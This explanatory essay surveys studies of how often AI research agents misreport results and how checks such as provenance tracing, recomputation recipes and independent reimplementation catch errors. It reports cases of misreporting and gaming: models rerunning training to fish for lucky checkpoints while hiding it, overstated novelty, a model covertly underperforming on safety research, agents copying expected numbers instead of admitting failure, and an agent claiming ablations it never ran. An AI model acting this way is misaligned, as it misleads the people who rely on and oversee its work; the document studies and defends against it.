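Two papers are too few to estimate an error rate, and the reviewers may have been biased against them. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Still, bias doesn't easily explain the reviewers' specific objections, since the AI reviewers raised many of them too.

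The other test, InnovationEval, comes from the research group Epoch AI and found more misleading reporting. The full report is Owen (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which Owen and Bye (2026) summarise under the same title. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips used to train AI) to invent a better technique for the later stages of training a language model. The benchmark was a technique published too recently to be in either model's training data.

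GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. But both models raised their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones, another case of the best-of-many problem. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also overstated how new the techniques were.

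Some shortfalls may be deliberate. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

### Eighteen analyses of the same eye data

Error rates are easier to measure when a trusted analysis of the same data already exists. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses one from a published study of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three Anthropic products, Chat, Code and Cowork. Of the 27 runs, nine only proposed research questions and 18 were meant to carry out the analysis. The agent drafted its own statistical plan in nine of those 18, and the researchers supplied one in the other nine. One run with a supplied plan produced nothing.

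When the agent wrote its own plan, seven of the nine runs included 5,794 eyes in the first analysis, although the published study had 5,978. The code dropped 184 eyes because it used "more than" where the published study had used "at least". All six Chat and Code runs made this mistake in separate sessions, so their agreement was not evidence that the count was right. The mistake had little effect on some results. The estimated median times, such as the time until a patient reached good vision, differed by no more than 0.01 years between runs.

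When the researchers gave the agent a plan, seven of the eight completed runs had the right number of eyes. (Wu and colleagues write that all eight did, but their table gives 5,809 for one.) But the agent made a different mistake by including the number of injections in the statistical model, even though the researchers had written in the plan to leave it out and explained why.

In four of the eight runs, this coincided with a badly wrong estimate. In the published study, being able to read five more letters on the eye chart at the start was associated with a 43% higher rate of reaching good vision. The estimates from these four runs were between 22% and 26%.

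A clinician then compared the 17 narrative summaries with the published findings. Eight were satisfactory, seven had a minor issue and two had clinically important errors. One of those two reported that one drug was better than another at restoring good vision, which the published study hadn't found. The other reported that patients who started with better sight kept good vision for a shorter time. The code had produced that backwards result, and the agent described it confidently. The numbers in the text nearly always matched the logs, so comparing the two would have found very few of these problems.

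Wu and colleagues later tested the reference analysis and found that it had flaws too. Several important variables violated an assumption of the statistical model, and the original code didn't account for eyes belonging to the same patient. The agent reproduced these flaws in its runs without checking for them. A match with the published result is therefore good evidence that the agent did the same analysis, but weaker evidence that the analysis was right.

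### Checking one statement at a time

Kosmos, a research agent from the company Edison Scientific, works on a dataset for up to 12 hours and then writes reports. Its developers (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025) took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to verify each one by doing their own analysis or searching the literature. The scientists couldn't see the agent's code or sources.

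They found 79.4% of the statements accurate. The share was 85.5% for statements from data analysis, 82.1% for statements from the literature and 57.9% for statements that interpreted the two together. Those percentages fit 8 errors in 55 statements, 5 in 28 and 8 in 19, respectively. Interpretation would then account for fewer than a fifth of the statements but more than a third of the errors.

Redoing the analysis is a demanding check, and a reasonable difference in method can be counted as an error. On the other hand, the developers chose the three reports themselves and described them as representative. The models behind Kosmos are at least a year old, so the overall rate may be out of date.

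### Why the rates differ

An earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench (2025), gave agents 201 topics from machine-learning workshops. Lee and colleagues report that it found fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of its coding-agent tasks. Their own figure is 84%, though the best agent's failure rate was 27%. The two tests counted different things, so the similar figures don't show that agents have failed to improve. Even within a single study, the rate can vary widely depending on what is counted.

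| Study | What counts as wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, all agents | A paper that fails any integrity item | 84% (114 of 135) |
| Same study, GPT-6 Astra | A paper that fails any integrity item | 27% (4 of 15) |
| Same study, GPT-6 Astra | A single integrity item | 2% |
| Wu and colleagues, agent's own plan | An analysis with the wrong number of eyes | 78% (7 of 9) |
| Same study, both kinds of plan | A summary with any issue | 53% (9 of 17) |
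| Same study, both kinds of plan | A summary with a clinically meaningful error | 12% (2 of 17) |
| Mitchener and colleagues | A single statement | 21% (21 of 102) |

The answer depends mostly on whether errors are counted per number or per report. Suppose each number in a report has a 4% chance of being wrong, which is the error rate in PaperAnchor, described in the next section. If the errors are independent, a report with 30 numbers has a 1 − 0.96^30, or about 71%, chance of containing at least one error. For a report with 100 numbers, the chance is 98%.

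But errors often aren't independent. In the invented clinic study, one bad join produced all three wrong numbers. If the 30 numbers fall into ten groups of three that are right or wrong together, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.96^10, or about 34%, even though 4% of the numbers are still wrong on average. The grades in *Into the Unknown* show the same effect. Claude Opus 5.5 passed slightly more of the integrity items than GPT-5.6 Sol (90% against 89%) but had fewer clean papers (four against six), so its failures must have affected more papers.

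The number of passing papers also depends on how strict the threshold is, though only for some agents. If passing 90% of the integrity items is enough, GPT-6 Astra goes from 11 passing papers to 13, GPT-5.6 Sol from six to nine and Claude Opus 5.5 from four to nine. The other six agents stay at zero. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) used a more lenient method, giving partial credit on real tasks from their own organisation. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored 65% on average, which doesn't mean that 65% of the tasks were done well enough to use. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra passed 84% of the items about deliverables and scientific requirements, but none of its papers reached the scientist's standard.

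Researchers also disagree about what counts as an integrity failure. Claude Opus 4.8 was tested in two of these studies, with nearly opposite results. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation in its two papers, while all 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown* failed on integrity, 12 of them because they contained numbers that contradicted the evidence. Kirgis and colleagues were looking for results that the agent had distorted to support a conclusion, whereas the *Into the Unknown* checklist also covers careless mismatches. The instruction to double-check the helpers may also have made a difference, as may having people rather than an AI model review the logs. The two studies can't separate these explanations.

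The same model can look excellent or unreliable depending on the task. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts on eight AI research tasks (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In *Into the Unknown*, 11 of the same model's 15 papers failed on integrity. *TasteVal* measures the score that a model's experiments reach, and a separate agent does the coding, so a false claim in a write-up wouldn't affect the result. Most people who commission an analysis have no such score and have to rely on the write-up.

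## How can a reported number be traced to the work behind it?

Each number in a write-up should be traceable to a particular run of the agent's code, and tests of this vary in strength. A presence test looks for the value anywhere in the agent's files. A provenance test checks that the value appears there as the result the write-up describes. A recomputation test repeats the calculation and compares the result with the reported number.

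### Why finding the value proves little

A research agent's files can hold hundreds of thousands of numbers, so almost any short decimal will match something. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) altered every decimal number in papers written from ten code repositories. They then searched each paper's repository for a plausible source for each original and altered number. They found one for 94.8% of the original numbers and 91.2% of the altered ones.

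Real errors get past a presence test just as easily as deliberately altered numbers do. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, sampled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers that agents wrote for *Into the Unknown*, and looked for the source of each by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings (such as a tolerance) or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, they traced 158 to the right result, 47 were misattributed, and 6 had no source in the files.

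Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were real values from the wrong place. The sample contained too many easily traced numbers, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%.

A tired person might make some of these mix-ups. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the proposed method's. A third gave a cost multiplier of 1.57, but the only match for that number was a log line showing that a step took 1.57 seconds.

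It would mostly be unfair to call these papers fabricated. Even the six numbers with no source aren't clearly inventions, since some came from earlier literature and others look like calculations the agent did while writing and never saved. But a wrong number still misleads readers who rely on it, and an error is harder to catch when the number wasn't invented. A presence test accepted 95% of the unsupported numbers in one set of papers and 87% in another.

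Two members of the team independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 94% of them. When one of them relabelled 20 numbers from an earlier batch, only 75% of the labels stayed the same, and every change was towards "wrong source". If anything, the study therefore undercounts misattribution, at least in these papers.

### Checking that the number belongs to the sentence

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a provenance checker that uses fixed rules and no AI model. It first collects the numbers in the paper that have a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, along with the words around each one. For a number in a table, those words are the row label, column heading and caption. It also collects every value in the agent's result files, along with its labels. It ignores code, notes and copies of the paper, because an agent can type a number there without an experiment having produced it.

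For each number in the paper, the checker finds the stored values that round to it at the printed precision. For example, a stored 0.0804 matches a reported 8.04%. The checker leaves out matches from long lists of raw data, since summary figures seldom come from those.

The checker then scores how well the words around the number match the labels on each stored value:

score = shared words ÷ √(distinct words in both × words around the number)

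For example, the sentence reporting the correct figure of 20.0% for the clinics without reminders might have six meaningful words and the label on the stored value five, with four in common. That makes seven distinct words, so the score is 4 ÷ √(7 × 6), or about 0.62, which is above the checker's minimum of 0.12.

Similar labels can produce a good score by chance, so the checker repeats the process with ten decoys, which are nearby values that the paper didn't report. For 20.0%, the decoys run from 19.0% to 21.0% in steps of 0.2, leaving out 20.0%. The checker certifies the number only if it scores higher than every decoy. Any number that fails goes to a person.

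Two real cases show how this check differs from a presence test. One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and a result file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, and the checker certified the number. Another paper reported an error of 0.1000 for one of its models. That value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker didn't certify it. The human label for this number, "wrong source", agreed with the checker.

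### What the certificates are worth

The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, 78 of them correctly, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). On papers set aside for a final test, it was right 27 times out of 29. The table shows how many good and bad numbers each method accepted, including Claude Opus 5.5, which judged the same numbers from the surrounding text and the three best-matching values.

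| Method | Traceable numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Presence test | 158 | 50 |
| Provenance checker | 78 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 150 | 19 |

The language model accepts far more of the traceable numbers than the other method does, but all 19 of its mistakes were misattributed numbers, the kind of error the check is meant to catch. The two methods work well together. Of the 129 numbers not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable.

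The scoring and the decoys protect against different errors. Matching the words accounts for nearly all of the checker's advantage on real misattributions. The decoys add nothing against those misattributions, but they cut the share of made-up values that the checker would certify from 18.9% to 1.3%, which would matter if an agent started inventing results.

The checker's main weakness is that it certifies only about 23% of the numbers in a paper. Most of the uncertified numbers were also traceable (19 of 31 in the final test and 61 of 95 in the earlier papers), so anyone who treated "not verified" as "false" would reject more traceable numbers than untraceable ones.

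The misses often had simple causes. Some numbers appeared in sentences that reported several results, which weakened the match to their source. For others, a log line or a vaguely labelled value scored higher than the true source. Clear labels in the result files would make more of an agent's work checkable without changing the work itself.

Other tracing tools raise similar false alarms. In *VeriLoop*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a number tracer on 18 reports they had confirmed were free of the problems their test scenarios were designed to provoke. It flagged 2 of 289 decimals, and both were legitimate. The code had computed one of them, the midpoint of two logged values, but never printed it. The other was quoted from the input data, which the tracer hadn't searched. In a separate test, the tracer flagged a result described as "1.4598 percentage points below" another because the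 log contained −1.4598.

### Large differences between agents, and between judges

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran their checker on 99 of the benchmark's 135 papers. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in papers by GPT-6 Astra and 63% in those by GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. The GPT-6 Astra average comes from only four papers. On the hand-labelled numbers, the checker recognised good ones about equally often for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the other agents, so file format probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

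Claude Opus 5.5 is an outlier because the benchmark's AI judge rated its integrity about as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that the agent gets its headline results right but is less careful with the rest, which the judge may miss because it applied only two or three number-tracing criteria per paper. Testing this would take more hand-labelling.

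Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the papers, using the official instructions and checklists, to test how much the benchmark's verdicts depend on the judge. It passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed 6. The two agreed on 22 papers. Of the other eight, Claude Opus 5.5 passed seven and GPT-6 Astra passed one.

Both judges were consistent when they graded the same paper again, so repeating the official grading wouldn't have revealed the disagreement. They ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI's, Anthropic's and the open-weight models) in the same order. The second judge was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents. The difference between groups could easily be chance in a sample this small, though it might also reflect favouritism. Nobody settled the disputed verdicts, so it isn't clear which judge was more accurate.

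### Recomputing the number from a recipe

A provenance checker has to guess which stored value a sentence refers to. The agent writing the sentence is in a better position to specify the calculation, and PaperAnchor requires it to. For every number it adds or changes, the agent puts an invisible tag in the paper, writes a recipe (a few lines of code that compute the value from the data), and describes the calculation in one line of plain English.

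A program then runs the recipe and applies three rules:

1. The result must round to the printed number.
2. The recipe must read data files that existed before the writing session and haven't changed since. Written notes don't count, because they may be out of date.
3. The recipe can't contain the printed number or do its own rounding.

The last two rules prevent an agent from saving the number it wanted in a new file and reading it back, or from writing a recipe that simply returns it.

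In Nguyen and Bagci's illustration, a draft gives a model's accuracy on 12 video frames as 84.8%. The recipe opens the results file, selects the records with 12 frames and computes the share of correct answers as 81.8421%. To pass, the result must be within 0.05 of 84.8. The program reports the mismatch and prompts the agent to check that the recipe computes what the sentence describes. If it does, the agent must correct the number without changing the recipe.

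To see how often such errors arise naturally, Nguyen and Bagci had Claude models revise papers based on ten real research repositories. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 then each used the raw data to recompute a random sample of 300 numbers that the revisions had added or changed. The two models agreed that 13 (about 4%) were wrong and disagreed about another 9, so the error rate could be as high as 7%.

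These percentages make the writers look slightly better than they should, because 85 of the 300 were classed by at least one of the auditing models as settings, conventions or otherwise not claims. Without those 85, the range is 6% to 10%.

The errors were small and plausible. One draft reported a 3.05% gain as 3.0%. Another gave an effect as 48 percentage points when the data showed 48 episodes out of 200, or 24 points.

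Team members then recomputed 122 of the numbers by hand, without seeing the models' labels, and found 16 errors, including two that both models had missed. The recipes caught 14 of the 16, while a simpler tool that looked for matching stored values caught 3. That tool also flagged many correct numbers, because the agents had calculated new results that weren't stored anywhere.

The recipe check also raises false alarms. It flagged 24 of the 193 numbers that both models marked as correct, sometimes only because the agent had omitted a tag or read the value from a note.

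Both errors that the recipes missed came from computing a slightly different quantity from the one intended. In one, the text gave 14 data series and the recipe also counted 14, but the right answer was 12 because two were variants of others. The program can't detect this kind of mistake, although a person comparing the one-line description with the sentence might. An audit by Claude Opus 5.5 caught 12 of the 16 errors, including both that the recipes missed, so the two checks together found all 16.

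### When the check has to run

Some systems revise a paper repeatedly to raise the score that an AI reviewer gives it, but wrong numbers hardly lower that score. Nguyen and Bagci changed five numbers in each of 60 recent machine-learning papers to values that contradicted the rest of the text, then had three Claude models review the papers. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values, but average scores fell by only 1.6 to 3.3 points out of 100. Two reviews of the same unaltered paper typically differed by 2 to 5 points.

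The count includes values that a reviewer repeated in its summary without objecting to them. Whether or not the reviewer objected, a system that checks only the score gets almost no warning.

The main experiment tested when a recipe check should run. Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors in 24 papers, at most six in each. Most made the paper's own method look better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then revised each paper in response to a review, under seven arrangements.

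| Arrangement | Errors left per paper | Agent turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| Check available as an optional tool | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| Random refusals of edits, with no check | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 audit after the session | 0.12 | 14.0, plus the audit |
| Automatic feedback after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Automatic blocking of edits that fail | 0 | 19.9 |
| Numbers filled in directly from recipes | 0 | 7.8 |

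Offering the check as an optional tool made no reliable difference, even though the agent had the same program and instructions. Automatic checks removed every planted error. The random refusals show that this improvement was not only due to interruptions making the agent more careful.

Blocking bad edits worked no better than reporting them and took more than twice as many turns. This held even when the agent had instructions not to weaken the headline results. The agent still corrected all 96 errors that made the results look better once the automatic check had given it the right values.

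With the optional tool, Claude Haiku 5.5 left 0.83 errors per paper and Claude Opus 5.5 left none, but both took more than five times as many turns as Claude Sonnet 5.5. The experiment didn't run either model without a check, so it can't separate the tool's effect from that of the extra turns. With automatic feedback, neither model left any errors.

The check caught every planted error, but it will probably do less well in ordinary use, because all of those errors were in numbers that already had a working recipe, the easiest case for this kind of check. Requiring recipes also reduced how many new numbers the agent added, from about 31 per paper to between 10 and 13. Whether that is a loss depends on how useful the missing numbers would have been.

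### Linking claims to evidence while writing

Another approach is to link claims to their evidence from the start of the writing process. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent of the same name from Google Cloud AI Research. Before drafting any paper text, the agent prepares an outline in which every factual claim has a tag pointing to its evidence, such as a line in the experiment log, a score file or a reference.

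The system then uses fixed rules to check that the evidence exists and that the reported score belongs to the chosen experiment. A language model looks for exaggerations and contradictions, and the system revises or drops the claims that fail. After the system writes the full draft, a separate step called the Claim Verifier compares each claim with its evidence again, because rewording can introduce new errors.

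Checking that a reported score came from the chosen experiment addresses a common cause of misattribution. Meng and colleagues compared ScientistOne with four other systems on five computing problems, rerunning the submitted code to see whether it produced the reported score. The AI Scientist v2 failed this test on 7 of 12 papers, and in 4 of those it had taken the score from a different experiment. In one case, the chosen program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, the score of another variant the system had tested. The part of the system that wrote the paper had received summaries of every stage and used the wrong one. In one of the four papers, the mistake understated the system's score.

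ScientistOne passed on all 12 of its papers. That is a good result, but its developers also designed the audit, and they had to adapt the other systems to problems those systems weren't built for.

Meng and colleagues also checked the tags. Across 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims (98%) matched the log line they pointed to. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the "80" in the name of an 80 GB chip.

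But a match only had to be within 5%. The 84.8% in the PaperAnchor illustration is less than 4% away from the true 81.8421%, so it would pass. This tolerance is reasonable for catching a score from the wrong experiment, but it is too loose to catch a typing error.

The tags also don't help a reader who has only the finished paper, because ScientistOne removes them at the end. Anyone commissioning work from such a system should ask for the tagged draft too.

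One of the 15 papers described its method as a search guided by a language model, but its code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. The score was still genuine and reproducible.

### When the number traces and is still wrong

There are other cases like ScientistOne's paper. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audited 96 reports by research agents along with their code. In 33 cases, running the code reproduced the reported results. But in 8 of those 33, the code had a problem that comparing the numbers would not reveal, such as a method that differed from the description or test data that had leaked into development.

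The calculation itself can also be wrong. In one analysis that Yang and colleagues examined, the agent fitted a model to separate segments of the data. When it calculated the typical error for each segment, it divided by the number of points in the whole dataset instead of the number in the segment, so every error figure in the report was wrong. The researchers' number tracer did not flag these figures because the log contained the same wrong values.

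The clinic report's 15.7% would pass all the tests in this section. It appears in the log, so it passes a presence test. It has the right label and appears next to the correct 20.0% for the other clinics, so a provenance checker would probably certify it. A recipe that reads the agent's joined table would return 15.714%, which rounds to the reported 15.7%.

PaperAnchor's rule about data files might help a little. If the agent had made the joined table during the writing session, the program would reject the table, and the recipe would have to start from the original files. But the agent would probably repeat the faulty join in the recipe and get 15.7% again, unless it had found the error. To get the true figure of 18.0%, someone has to go back to the list of appointments and count them without the join.

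## What does repeating an analysis show, and what does it leave open?

Recounting the clinic appointments without the join would catch the error, but some other ways of repeating the analysis would miss it. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) classifies repetitions by what stays the same. Someone can rerun the original code on the original data, write new code from a description of the method, or try another reasonable method on the same data. Applying a similar method to new data tests whether the finding holds beyond the original sample.

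The table applies all four to the clinic report, which gave 15.7% for the reminder clinics when the true share was 18.0%.

| Form of repetition | Result for the reminder clinics | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun of the agent's code | 15.7% again | Missing files, or numbers that the code doesn't produce |
| Independent reimplementation from the appointments table | 18.0% | Coding errors and vague descriptions of the method |
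| Different method on the same data, such as leaving out late cancellations | Depends on the method | Conclusions that rest on one choice |
| New data, such as next year's appointments | Varies by chance | Findings that hold only in the original sample |

Using a different method exposes the faulty join only if the new analysis starts from the appointments table. A second agent that starts from the joined table will count 400 appointments twice, whatever method it uses. Running the old script on next year's appointments would also repeat the faulty join.

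Results from new data also vary by chance, which the example has ignored so far. With 1,000 appointments in each group, the 2-point difference has a standard error (its typical random variation) of about 1.75 points. Even if the underlying rates stayed the same, a correct count of new data would show a difference of 4.3 points or more about one time in ten, which could seem to confirm the wrong figure.

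### What a successful rerun establishes

Agents can now do most reruns on their own. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents the data and code from 54 papers and set them 221 tasks. For nearly all of these, the researchers had already run the code three times and got identical results. Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right and OpenAI's Codex got 62.1%. Codex often failed because a software package was missing or the code pointed to a folder on the original author's computer.

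Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code were missing. Both agents recognised this every time when they didn't have the published paper. When the paper was added to the folder, Claude Code recognised it in only 63.3% of attempts, and Codex in 90%. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't produce it. An agent that checks a report by rerunning its code should therefore not see the report, even though having the paper slightly improved overall accuracy.

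Some journals employ data editors, who rerun authors' code before publication. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) cites an average cost of about $365 per study at ten leading economics journals, and about $750 per article for the American Economic Association. *Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) describes an AI-assisted workflow meant to make such checks cheaper.

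Success rates depend heavily on how an analysis is repeated. *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (2026) covers 110 articles from journals that require authors to share data and code, and Gusev and Bernal Neira collect the rates for other fields.

| What researchers repeated | Form | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in 110 economics and political science articles | Rerun | More than 85% |
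| 204 papers in *Science*, with data and code requested from the authors | Rerun | 26% |
| 255 machine-learning papers | Reimplementation from the text | 63.5% |
| Statistically significant results in the 110 articles | Different method, same data | 72% stayed significant in the same direction |
| Results in psychology | New data | 36% |
| Results in experimental economics | New data | 61% |

These figures are not error rates, because a rerun can fail when nobody sends the data, and a finding can fail on new data when the first result was due to chance. The gap between the first two rows suggests that rules on sharing help, but the papers come from different fields and years, which could also explain it.

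An analysis can also rerun successfully and still contain serious errors, as an experiment by Brodeur and colleagues shows. They work with the Institute for Replication, which coordinates checks of social-science papers. In 2024 they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead and could not read the article, data or code themselves. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published paper, look for coding errors and propose further tests.

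| Teams | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only (33) | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted (35) | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led (35) | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

Every event included papers with coding errors that the organisers already knew about, such as badly merged datasets. Teams could reproduce the published numbers without fixing these errors, just as rerunning the clinic script returns 15.7%. The AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as often as the human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors.

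The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Claude Code did so well on Alizadeh and colleagues' reruns that the 37% is almost certainly out of date, but high scores on reruns aren't evidence that newer agents would find the errors.

### Writing the analysis a second time

Companies that run clinical trials often use double programming for important results. Two programmers independently analyze the same data using the same written plan, then compare their output and investigate any differences. This catches slips in either program, such as a bad join, but a mistake in the plan will appear in both programs.

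Kohler and colleagues had agents do something close to the second programmer's job for 48 economics and political science papers. A language model wrote a description of each paper's method and blanked out the numbers in its tables. The agent received this description, the empty tables and the least processed version of the data, but neither the paper nor its code. In early versions of the system, agents that could see the results often just copied them.

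Depending on the agent, 75% to 91% of the estimates had the same sign as the original. Always guessing "positive" would have matched the sign 68% of the time, so the weakest agent did only a little better. For the best agent, more than 80% of the estimates fell within the original's margin of error (1.96 standard errors).

Human checkers had already reproduced all 48 papers with the original code, so the mismatches were unlikely to come from code that didn't produce the published numbers. The researchers' AI tool attributed the largest share of mismatches to papers that described their methods incompletely or incorrectly. For example, one paper didn't mention that its dataset coded Democrats as 200, so one agent guessed 100 and another guessed 200. The exact shares are uncertain because human auditors confirmed only 33 of the 49 causes they checked.

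A mismatch is a reason to compare the two programs, but it alone doesn't show that the first is wrong. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that its agent, Faraday, failed to replicate several results the researchers were confident in. The same agent can also get different results when it repeats an analysis. When Kohler and colleagues ran two of their agents again on 20 papers, between 25% and 32% of the matched estimates differed between runs by more than the original margin of error.

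### Why a second agent is only partly independent

A second agent can repeat the first one's mistake for at least three reasons. If both use the same model, they may have the same habits, as when six separate sessions all dropped the same 184 eyes from the study of macular degeneration. If both receive the same vague request, they may misinterpret "missed appointment" in the same way. And if the second agent receives the first one's cleaned data, it inherits any errors made in cleaning it.

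People who work separately also tend to make the same errors. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 students write the same program separately. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the design with coding agents, and varies the model, the programming language and the software that runs the agent. Anyone commissioning a second analysis can vary the same three things, though different models also share some errors.

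Repeating an analysis in a fresh session of the same model still has some value. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025) describes a system for checking research on the inner workings of AI models. In one step, the same model tries to reproduce an experiment in a new session without seeing the report. Other steps compare the report with the code. In one kind of failure the paper reports, an agent claimed to have run ablation studies, which remove part of a system to see what changes, but the code showed that it hadn't. A checker that hasn't read the report can't be misled by such a claim, but it may still misread the original question in the same way as the first agent.

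For the clinic study, the second agent should get the health service's question and the original files, but not the first agent's code, report or joined table. Someone should also decide what counts as a missed appointment before either agent starts.

### A person repeats an agent's work

In January 2026, Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, released a paper in which Claude Code had replicated and extended one of his studies. The 2020 study found that sending every voter a ballot by mail raised turnout but had little effect on either party's share of the vote. *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* (Straus and Hall, 2026) reports an audit of the new paper. Graham Straus, a doctoral student, did the audit separately from Hall and collected the additional election data himself.

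Claude Code reproduced the original estimates exactly, but this was closer to a rerun than to an independent reimplementation. In the Niskanen Center's *Can AI vibe research replace social science?*, Hall says he gave Claude the paper and its replication files to plan the work. Claude Code then started from the original authors' final dataset, so the match doesn't test how they built it.

Extending the analysis to the 2020 to 2024 elections required new data. Claude Code found the right date for 29 of the 30 California counties that had adopted a new voting law. Straus at first made the same mistake on the remaining county, because the official website was confusing. A person and an AI can therefore make the same error when they rely on the same source.

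The agent also left out most of the races for governor and the Senate in Utah and Washington. It collected 378 county-level results, while Straus collected 611. This hardly affected the main estimate, a Democratic gain of 0.3 percentage points in Claude Code's version and 0.4 in Straus's.

The definition of universal mail voting mattered more. Claude Code counted a California county as having it from the date the county adopted the new law. But in 2020, the state began sending every voter a mail ballot, even in counties that had not adopted the law. When Straus counted all California counties as having universal mail voting from 2020 onwards, his estimate rose from 0.4 to 0.9 points. Rechecking the adoption dates would not have revealed this problem, because finding it required knowing about the statewide change or asking whether adopting the law still meant the same thing.

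The agent's additional analyses were weaker. It skipped a comparison requested in the prompt and kept too few records of how it collected the data. It also described one analysis as covering only counties that eventually adopted the law, but its code included others. This is only one paper, and Hall helped write the original, but because Straus collected data separately, the audit is more convincing than a reading of the report would be.

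People make mistakes in audits too. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a comparison in which an agent and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims. A third check of the disagreements found errors on both sides.

### Opposite conclusions from the same data

The clinic report has a correct count, which a careful reimplementation can find. Many research questions leave more choices to the analyst. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) measured how far agents could use those choices to reach a conclusion they were inclined to believe.

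The researchers picked four questions on which published research disagrees: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether body weight depends on the balance between two groups of gut bacteria. For each question, they wrote two personas, which were short paragraphs stating opposing beliefs. They gave each agent one persona and the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and didn't ask any agent for a particular result.

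The 160 agents, twenty for each persona, used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent went through ten rounds of fitting ten statistical models and looking at the results, then chose one of its 100 models to report.

On all four questions, the agents' conclusions tended to match their assigned beliefs. Agents with the pro-immigration persona tended to find that immigration increases support for the welfare state, while agents with the opposite persona tended to find that it reduces support. The average gap between their estimates was 2.0 percentage points of support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. Human research teams with opposing views had produced a gap of 2.8 points from the same survey data.

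The gap was close to zero in the first round. It grew as the agents saw results and decided what to try next, then widened again when they chose which model to report. For example, two agents with opposing personas both found a small negative effect using a simple model. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a consistent finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting it and added controls. Both responses are reasonable, but each agent questioned only the results it didn't expect.

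The choice of immigration measure had a large effect on the results. Models using the number of immigrants living in a country usually gave negative results, while models using the number arriving tended to give positive ones. Pro-immigration agents used arrivals more often.

### What the reviewers could and couldn't see

An AI reviewer running on a different model, GPT-5.4, found no major methodological errors in 137 of the 160 analyses (86%). People with PhD-level statistical training then reviewed 40 of the analyses, three to each, without knowing that an AI had produced them. For 31 of the 40 (78%), at least two of the three reviewers passed the analysis.

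The human reviewers agreed only weakly, scoring 0.30 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On average they passed 69% of the analyses. These figures imply that two reviewers gave the same verdict about 60% of the time, compared with about 57% if each had passed 69% of the analyses at random.

The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses. If it also passed about 86% of that sample, random verdicts with the same pass rate would match about as often. Miao and colleagues prefer AC1 because some other measures give low scores when most items pass. They describe the AI's agreement with the human majority as moderate, but a pass is still very weak evidence that any particular analysis is sound.

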